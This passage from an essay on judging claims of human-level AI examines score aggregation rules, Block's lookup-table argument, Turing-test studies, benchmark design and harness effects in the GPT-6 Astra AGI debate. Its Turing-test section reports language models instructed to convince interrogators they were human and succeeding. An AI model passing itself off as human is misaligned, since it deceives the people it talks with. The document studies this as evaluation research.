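The lowest score has a drawback of its own. It changes only when the weakest ability improves, so it would have recorded no progress at all from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise with the generalized mean, a formula that includes the ordinary average and the lowest score as special cases. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

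M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, where 1/p has no value, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, in which low scores count more heavily. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

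A made-up machine with only two scores, 90 and 10, shows the effect. The other columns give Fourati's results for the real models:

| Rule | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1 | 31.5 | 7 | 24 |

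Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Fourati's proposed measure, in the last row, cuts GPT-5's score by more than half and GPT-4's by about three quarters. GPT-4's score drops more because it had four zeros, compared with one for GPT-5.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The exact geometric mean is zero, because the scores are multiplied together and some of them are zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth would give about 31, and using a millionth of a millionth would give about 4. The 24 is less sensitive to this choice, but nearly all of it comes from the positive values of p, where high scores can still make up for a zero.

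As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another difficult reasoning test. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and two rough matches with reasoning tests can't show that the formula weights hearing or memory correctly.

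The measure is more useful for showing where improvement would matter. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of 0% for storing memories and is otherwise unchanged. On the current scores, this would raise the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean from 0 to 54. Someone tracking progress might reasonably prefer a measure that responds to such improvements, but deciding whether a machine has reached strong AI still requires the lowest score, because Fourati's measure can rise a long way while one ability remains below the human standard.

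Even the lowest of the ten domain scores may be too generous, because each is a total that can hide zeros. GPT-5's 7 for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and working out other people's beliefs with half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation (picking up an unstated rule from feedback). Its 6 for auditory processing comes entirely from recognizing speech and from the quality of its own voice. It scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart. In seven of the ten domains, it scored zero on at least one component. So a judge who applies the lowest-score rule must also say how finely to divide the abilities, and "every psychological task" suggests a fine division.

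### What the 2025 scores can tell us

These scores describe GPT-4 and GPT-5 as Hendrycks and colleagues tested them in 2025. Their website still listed only those two models in August 2026, and no newer model appears to have a published score on the same ten domains. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, Khoja said the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the GPT-5 figures as its "frontier-model scores". The 2025 scores no longer describe the best systems, so they are more useful for showing how the rules work than for settling what a machine can do now.

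*A minimal dynamical model* also shows how easily human standards get mixed up. It combines eight of the ten domains into a machine score of about 52 and divides this by a human score of about 96 to get a ratio of 0.54. But 100 on the human scale is the population average, while 100 on the machine scale is the performance of a well-educated adult who has mastered the whole test. The paper lists this mismatch as a limitation and doesn't present the ratio as a valid comparison of intelligence. Neither the ratio nor GPT-5's 57% means that the model was a little over half as intelligent as an average person.

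The choice between median and well-educated adults makes little difference to the verdict on GPT-5, because it fell short of ordinary people at some tasks. Almost any adult can recall a conversation from yesterday. Khoja and Hiscott also report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a test of spatial reasoning where people average 88.9%. GPT-5 would therefore have failed the lowest-score rule under any of the human standards considered here.

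### Holding people to the same rule

Suppose we judged people by the rule that a machine must be above the median on all ten faculties. If the ten abilities were independent, so that someone's score on one was no guide to the others, a person would have a one-in-two chance on each. Passing would be like tossing ten heads in a row:

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

Real abilities are not independent. As Fourati notes, people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. Suppose instead that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and that the scores follow the bell curve that statisticians call a normal distribution. We can then write a person's score on ability i as

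scoreᵢ = (G + Eᵢ) / √2

Here G is a general component that contributes to all ten scores, and Eᵢ is a component specific to ability i. G, E₁, …, E₁₀ are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Any two scores share only G, which supplies half the variance of each, so they correlate at 0.5. The median score is 0.

The person is above the median on ability i when G + Eᵢ > 0, or equivalently when G > −Eᵢ. They are above the median on all ten abilities when G is greater than all of −E₁, …, −E₁₀. The bell curve is symmetrical, so each −Eᵢ has the same distribution as G. G and the ten −Eᵢ are therefore eleven independent numbers from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the person is above the median on all ten abilities is 1 in 11.

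The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure will vary between pairs of abilities. But unless the abilities are almost perfectly correlated, most people will be below the median on at least one. Under the same assumptions, only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

Measurement error causes a similar problem for machines. If each test is as likely to err upwards as downwards, and the errors are independent, a machine whose true ability is exactly at the median on all ten faculties will score above the median on all of them only once in 1,024 attempts, on average. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, and recommend reporting the uncertainty around each score. A judge should therefore count a shortfall as a failure only when it is larger than the likely error.

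If the rule were meant to determine whether something has general intelligence, it would be absurd to call the standard "human-level" when ten people in eleven fail it. People who are hopeless with maps or can't carry a tune still have general intelligence, and it would be a double standard to deny it to a machine that was merely slightly below the median at one thing.

But strong AI is a claim about humans collectively. Whatever one person does badly, someone else usually does well, and people get by because they can ask each other for help. So a machine that matches humans on every task has to match each person at the tasks that person is good at. The median even seems too lenient for this purpose. By symmetry with the 1-in-11 figure, only 1 person in 11 is below the median on all ten abilities. If a machine were exactly at the median on everything, the other ten people would each be better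 than it at something.

So the rule can still be a valid test of strong AI even though most people fail it, but this limits what we can infer from a machine's failure. To judge whether a machine is as broadly capable as an ordinary person, we would need a rule that most people pass. We could, for example, require the machine to score above the bottom 5% of people on all ten abilities. About 60% of people would pass if the abilities were independent, and about 75% if every pair correlated at 0.5. GPT-5 would almost certainly have failed even this easier test in 2025, because it forgot everyone it met, which very few adults do.

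## Testing a machine and reading the result

Even a careful test of a machine is easy to misread. The machine may pass without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. A test that works well on people may also measure something else in a machine.

### Running the test

Suppose the task is learning a card game from its rules, and the human standard is a sample of ordinary adults. Burnell and colleagues recommend most of what a tester should do:

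1. Write new items and keep them private. The testers invent card games that nobody has published, since the machine may have read thousands of pages about rummy. They include some games that people find easy, because machines sometimes fail at those.
2. Use several formats. Some rules come in writing and others as a demonstration. Some questions ask which moves are legal, and others require playing a whole game. The quirks of one format can raise or lower a score, for people as well as machines.
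3. Give the people and the machine the same conditions, including instructions, worked examples, ways of answering and tools. If the machine may write a program to search for good moves, the people should have a computer too.
4. Repeat the runs, since results vary from one to the next.
5. Have an independent group check both the games and the results.

The number of runs needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a machine's true chance of winning is p, its win rate over n independent runs will fall within 2√(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. For a machine that wins 70% of the time, that margin is 29 percentage points after 10 runs, 9 after 100 and 3 after 1,000. The test also needs a variety of games, because repeated runs of one game show only how reliably the machine plays that game.

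The testers should also report the typical run, not the best one. A machine that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The people it is compared with should get the same number of attempts as the machine.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. The score then depends partly on the harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory. The next section describes a case where the harness made a large difference.

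### Passing without the ability

Suppose a published test has 500 questions, and a machine's training text included 300 of them with their answers. On questions it has never seen, the machine gets 40% right. If it has memorized all 300 answers, it will score (300 + 0.4 × 200) / 500, or 76%. The testers can detect the memorization by writing new questions and comparing the scores. They should also give both sets to people, in case the new questions are harder.

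*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that converses entirely from memory. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour, then keep those in which one party's replies all make sense. To give the replies a consistent character, they might write what a certain Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After each further message, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. Its replies will make sense for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator asks. Block still thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". He credited any good pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

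The table of stored replies would be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 possibilities for each character, so the number of possible texts of 1,000 characters (less than half a page) is

27^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^1431

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. Block considered a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. He pointed out that the machine could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10^750 conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

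To the objection that no such table could exist, Block answered that his argument needs only its logical possibility, because his target was a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, the table would be intelligent in any world where it existed. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies. Block also rejected the objection that the table would eventually run out of replies, saying that people would too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

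For someone testing a real machine, however, the size of the lookup table matters. Nobody can store an answer to every possible question, so a machine that replies sensibly for an hour to questions nobody foresaw must be working out at least some of its replies. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of how a machine works inside, even if it doesn't define intelligence. But this argument doesn't apply to a short, published test, because ten thousand questions and answers fit easily on a phone. Block suggested that a modest store of replies and some conversational tricks might let a machine do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject.

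Block's table is not a counterexample to the performance standard. A machine that has memorized an exam fails on new questions, but the table covers every question that could be asked within the hour. Block extended the idea to a robot with stored responses to every sequence of sights and sounds. If that robot could exist, it would meet the performance standard until its table ran out, and his argument would show only that it had no intelligence of its own.

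His example of a chess player is closer to what a tester might meet. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. He always scores one point out of two, from either a win and a loss or two draws. The organizers need only remove one grandmaster to find out how well Jones plays.

### A Turing test with 1,023 games

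Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of Turing's test with two separate groups, undergraduates at UC San Diego and people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human.

The researchers tested four systems. Three were language models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s program that looks for key words in a message and turns them into stock replies. The researchers instructed all three language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona prompt that asked them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

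| System | Persona prompt | Games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. When the models had the persona prompt, interrogators picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real people, whom they chose in only 27% of its games.

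The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems, given suitable prompts, were judged to be the human at least 50% of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, including a separate replication with 15-minute conversations. The undergraduates were slightly better than the online group at spotting the machine, possibly because they could ask about the campus they shared with the human player.

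If shared background helps, passing should be harder for a machine in a smaller language and culture. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish. The researchers expected the language model to have more difficulty for this reason, but it met the criterion for passing that they had registered beforehand. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Scoring a correct verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0 gives an average of 0.03, where 0 is chance.

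That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were few games. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. A small study can easily miss a difference between the judges' accuracy and chance, so it can't establish that there is none.

These tests measure whether a machine can pass for a stranger in a short typed conversation. Interrogators in the American study mostly made small talk, which tests few other abilities. ELIZA, which has almost no knowledge and can't reason, did slightly better than GPT-4o. This is the clearest sign that the test wasn't measuring knowledge or reasoning. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the successful models won by making mistakes as a person would.

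### Failing with the ability

GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time with the persona prompt but only 36% of the time without it. A tester who had left out the prompt might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people who compare humans with machines often neglect the difference between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it shows on a particular occasion. (Block made a similar distinction when he noted that a paralysed person keeps the capacity to reply sensibly.) One of Firestone's examples concerns image-recognition programs that label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. Such a program has to choose from a fixed list of labels. It can't answer that the picture is just a pattern that looks a little like a starfish,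 so its answer can look like a complete failure to see. When people had to choose between such labels too, they picked the program's label much more often than chance would predict.

Identical test conditions aren't always fair. If the only way to answer an arithmetic question is to click on a tiny box, a machine with poor control of the pointer, or a person with a tremor, may fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

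A builder can use this distinction to excuse any failure, so testers should remove the suspected obstacle, change nothing else and see whether the score rises. If it does, they may have removed an obstacle, or they may have done part of the task for the machine. The persona prompt arguably did both. Bergen suggested that the models have the ability to appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take. GPT-4.5 showed that it could play a character from a description, but deciding which character will convince a stranger is a separate task. A machine with strong AI would need to do both, since people need no persona prompt to seem human.

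### When a human test measures something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and a test can have it for people but not for machines. Psychologists often test short-term memory by reading out a series of digits and asking the person to repeat them. Most adults can repeat about seven. A language model that receives the digits as text still has them in its input when it answers, so for the model this is mainly a test of copying.

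We can also use a person's score to infer abilities that weren't on the test. Someone who passes a difficult law exam can almost certainly follow a conversation and notice that a contract is missing a page, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam can do both. We need separate evidence to make the same inference about a machine.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in machines by treating 39 language models as test takers and 14 AI benchmarks as the tests. He used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test takers. Across five benchmarks and the 19 models with complete results, this sum accounted for 90% of the variance. The figure for people is typically 40% to 60%, so the models appear to have a stronger general factor than people do.

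This is partly because the models came out at different times. Among children aged four to twelve, the taller ones know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, later language models did better than early ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%. What remains could reflect a shared ability, but it could also arise because the models learned from much of the same text and their developers worked to improve scores on these benchmarks. Krakauer cites an earlier study of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, in which a common factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They concluded that the models showed achievement rather than intelligence, meaning something closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

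The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. On four benchmarks, the general component's share dropped from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the groups contain only eight and four models, too few, as he says, to confirm the change.

He also subtracted the general component from the scores on the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign that the general factor hides competing specialisms. But an average close to that is almost unavoidable, because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights and each model's remainders must therefore add up to about zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

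The positive correlations are more informative, because they go against this arithmetic. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53). These correlations suggest that the models differ in at least two ways that the general component doesn't capture, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

A judge can't assume that a machine that scores well on one test also has related abilities, as a person would. In Krakauer's data, coding scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on a hard test of general knowledge, although he allowed correlations based on as few as five models. It is safer to test each ability directly, in more than one way. For example, repeating fifty digits is a poor test of a machine's memory if the machine can't recall a name after an hour of other work.

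### As good as people, or the same as people

Interrogators who couldn't tell the machine from the person would have picked each as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, so they must have been responding to some difference between its behavior and that of the real people, even if they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, tested resemblance on a larger scale. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including word association, conversation and detecting objects in pictures, and ran 72,191 tests in which human or AI judges assessed the responses. The narrowing gap they found is in how well AI imitates people, which on some tasks differs from how well it performs. A machine that finds every car in a photograph, including those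 that people overlook, is better at detecting objects but less like a person. In word association, hardly any answer counts as better than another, so testers can measure little besides resemblance.

Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a model called Centaur specifically to resemble people, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained a LLaMa language model to predict each choice in written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In one common kind of experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. If Centaur gives a probability of 0.8 to the machine the person chooses, its penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, compared with about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

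Centaur has to predict people's choices, including their mistakes. A program that always chose the better slot machine would win more money than most people, but it would poorly predict the choices of anyone who was still experimenting or had drawn the wrong conclusion. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it wasn't trained on more accurately than psychologists' existing models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

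Bowers and colleagues (2025) objected in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that a model can predict people's choices without making them the way people do. They found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, while people manage about seven. It could also give a reaction time of one millisecond, which is too fast for any human nervous system. These results are strong evidence against treating Centaur as a general model of the mind, but it still predicts choices well in experiments like those it was trained on. Binz and colleagues also used it more modestly, to find patterns in people's choices that simpler theories had missed and then improve those theories.

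Strong AI doesn't require a machine to share human memory limits, such as forgetting the eighth digit in a list. But to do well on some psychological tasks, a machine has to predict what people will do, including their mistakes. For example, someone choosing a present for a friend has to guess what the friend will like, even if the friend has bad taste.

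## A worked judgment: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence

OpenAI released its language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four days, the company's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train the model, said that AGI had arrived. Neither used the term "strong AI", so a judge first has to work out what they were claiming.

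### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, according to TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said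 that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI on Astra and said that 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips were coming. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no definition, and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from other people.

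A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared the claim with the public evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. TNW credits Brockman with one of OpenAI's own definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans", but that doesn't help a judge much. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

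*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman's reason was Astra's ability to operate a computer, which he saw as a possible start of the AGI era. Operating a computer is useful, but it is only one group of tasks.

### Which tasks, and compared with whom

According to the AGI Society, the evaluations of Astra cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI reported most of the scores itself:

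| Test | What the machine has to do | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Write software and run systems by typed commands | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business procedures with several steps | 41.4% |

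The AGI Society lists these scores without human scores for comparison. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be a serious shortfall if office workers would complete 95% of the tasks, but it would put Astra ahead of them if they would complete only 30%. The mathematics score is easier to interpret because hardly any adult could solve such problems, but it doesn't measure performance at office work.

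Outside testers found less improvement than OpenAI did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis has since replaced that version of the index with a harder one. A tie can't show whether either model matches people, but it is evidence against the idea that Astra does and Sol didn't.

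### Learning a game without instructions

The best evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to experiment to learn what the guards do, what counts as winning and how to win. A language model receives each frame of the game as text. The score depends both on finishing and on using few actions, so a machine that tries every possibility scores badly.

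This test meets several requirements for a fair one. The games are unfamiliar, an outside group ran the evaluation, and there is a human comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes testing about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

That baseline is a little stricter than it sounds, because the median includes only people who finished the level. Suppose ten people try a level and six finish, in 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90 actions. The median is 50. A machine that finishes in 45 beats the baseline and does better than seven of the ten people, counting the four who gave up. In the run that ARC Prize compared with people, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

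ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which seems to describe people collectively. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both wasted actions and unfinished levels lowered that score.

### Why one model got two scores

ARC Prize gave Astra two scores on games it hasn't published, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness was different.

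The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see a record of its past moves and any notes it chose to write. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

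OpenAI had already tried these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
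| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures are the best in each column, but they come from different rows. The harness made a difference of 36 points at the max setting and 45 at high. Live Science mentions that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the published one 99.9%, which looked suspicious to some. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may have switched from the max setting to the best-scoring one. That would still be choosing the most flattering run, though it added only 1.3 points.

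In the bottom row, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even though reasoning effort was set to none, which should leave little private reasoning to keep. Perhaps much of the gain comes from better handling of the game's history, or the model reasons somewhere that the setting doesn't control.

### Is the machine the model or the whole system?

Someone who counts the whole system as the machine will say that 99.9% is the fair score. The Standard harness puts a model in roughly the position of a chess team in which a different player makes each move, guided only by the record of the game and whatever notes earlier players left. Such a team might lose to a mediocre player who could remember her own plan. ARC Prize's human testers, by contrast, kept their train of thought from one move to the next. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and sells them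 that way. TNW confirms that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, so a test that removes them measures a machine that hardly anyone would use.

Someone who thinks the machine is the model will prefer the 62.7% score. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies, which requires the same minimal interface for all of them, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This view has some merit, because deciding what to write down is itself a psychological task, and a person who knew they would forget their reasoning would take careful notes. A good harness can also hide the differences between models. Strands Agents, an open-source harness project, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's software, compared with 30.16% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize hasn't vouched for that result.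 If it holds up, we can learn less about Astra in particular from a near-perfect score than the launch suggested.

For strong AI, the whole system seems the right thing to test, because the standard concerns what a machine can do, and every machine needs some software around it. But if a builder put solutions to the games into the harness, the score would reflect the builder's ability instead of the machine's. So the harness may preserve the model's own reasoning but shouldn't add anyone else's reasoning about the task. By ARC Prize's description, the Provider Adapter meets this condition. ARC Prize also tried a setup called PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver. The solver counts as Astra's work, but that run isn't a fair comparison with people who had no computer or even a scratch pad.

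The same system also has to take all the other tests. A claim of strong AI can't combine a puzzle score from one harness with office scores from another, or count results from a different model. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalize and check it.

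Astra probably matches ordinary people on this one kind of task with either harness. Even its score of 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of games and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the unpublished ones.

### What the evidence leaves out

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of intelligence. ARC Prize largely agrees, and said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals. Most of the other public results concern work done at a computer, and the evidence is thin or missing for at least four groups of abilities.

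Lasting learning is the most important ability to test. Astra learns the rules of a game while playing it, but its score can't show whether it would still know them a month later. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in notes on a scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts as expected. He is right if the standard is performance, but then someone has to test the model and its notes together over a suitable period. They could give Astra and a new employee the same job for a month, correct both when they go wrong, and compare their work in the final week. An OSWorld task is far too short to show lasting learning, since it takes Astra about 40 minutes, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

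Social skill is another. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models' results on Turing's imitation game, and passing for a human stranger in a short chat tests much less social skill than comforting a friend for several weeks.

The evidence on whether Astra knows the limits of its own knowledge is hard to interpret. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra's rate of made-up answers was 4.2%. On a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis it was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The tests evidently measure different things, and neither has a human score for comparison. TNW reports that OpenAI's published rate briefly changed to 2% on launch day. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI hadn't said how many questions the internal test contained.

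Finally, the AGI Society's list of areas in which testers have evaluated Astra doesn't include hearing, touch or movement.

Results since the launch have mostly added detail about office work. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and also did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents, though it used far less text to complete software tasks. These results help show whether Astra can do people's jobs, but they don't fill the gaps in lasting learning, touch or movement.

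### The case that Astra qualifies

In early 2026, before Astra existed, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen of UC San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that language models already had general intelligence. Erika Johnson described their argument in an article for the university. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test with 1,023 games.)

They define general intelligence by breadth, meaning abilities in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Then they remove requirements that people don't meet either. No one knows everything or can do every cognitive task. Intelligence doesn't have to work as it does in humans, and it doesn't have to exceed theirs. For what remains, they think no single test is decisive, so they look for increasingly demanding evidence, as we do with people:

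1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough for a Turing test.
2. Expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, with competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that current models have reached the second level and that very few people reach the third. They answer the objection that models make things up by saying that people have false memories, and the objection that models lack bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

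Astra makes this case stronger because it learned unpublished games with unstated rules faster than most people. Such games are a good test of critics' long-standing claim that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail at anything truly new. Astra's record at operating a computer also adds to the breadth of the evidence.

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas would have granted the point years ago. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he argues that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

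*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that the four academics slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though its larger complaint is that they are asking the wrong question. The slip matters here because a weakness compatible with general intelligence can still rule out strong AI. The four academics deny that general intelligence requires universal mastery, so even if their argument succeeds completely, it doesn't show that any machine has strong AI.

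Their comparison with people is also weak because expert-level success in a machine doesn't guarantee the ordinary abilities that the same success would imply in a person. Hawking could barely move, but he could remember the people he worked with, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

### The case that it doesn't

The claim is easier to refute than to support, since one psychological task on which Astra clearly falls short of human level is enough. Walsh predicted that testers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and said he would eat his hat if they didn't, but he didn't name a task.

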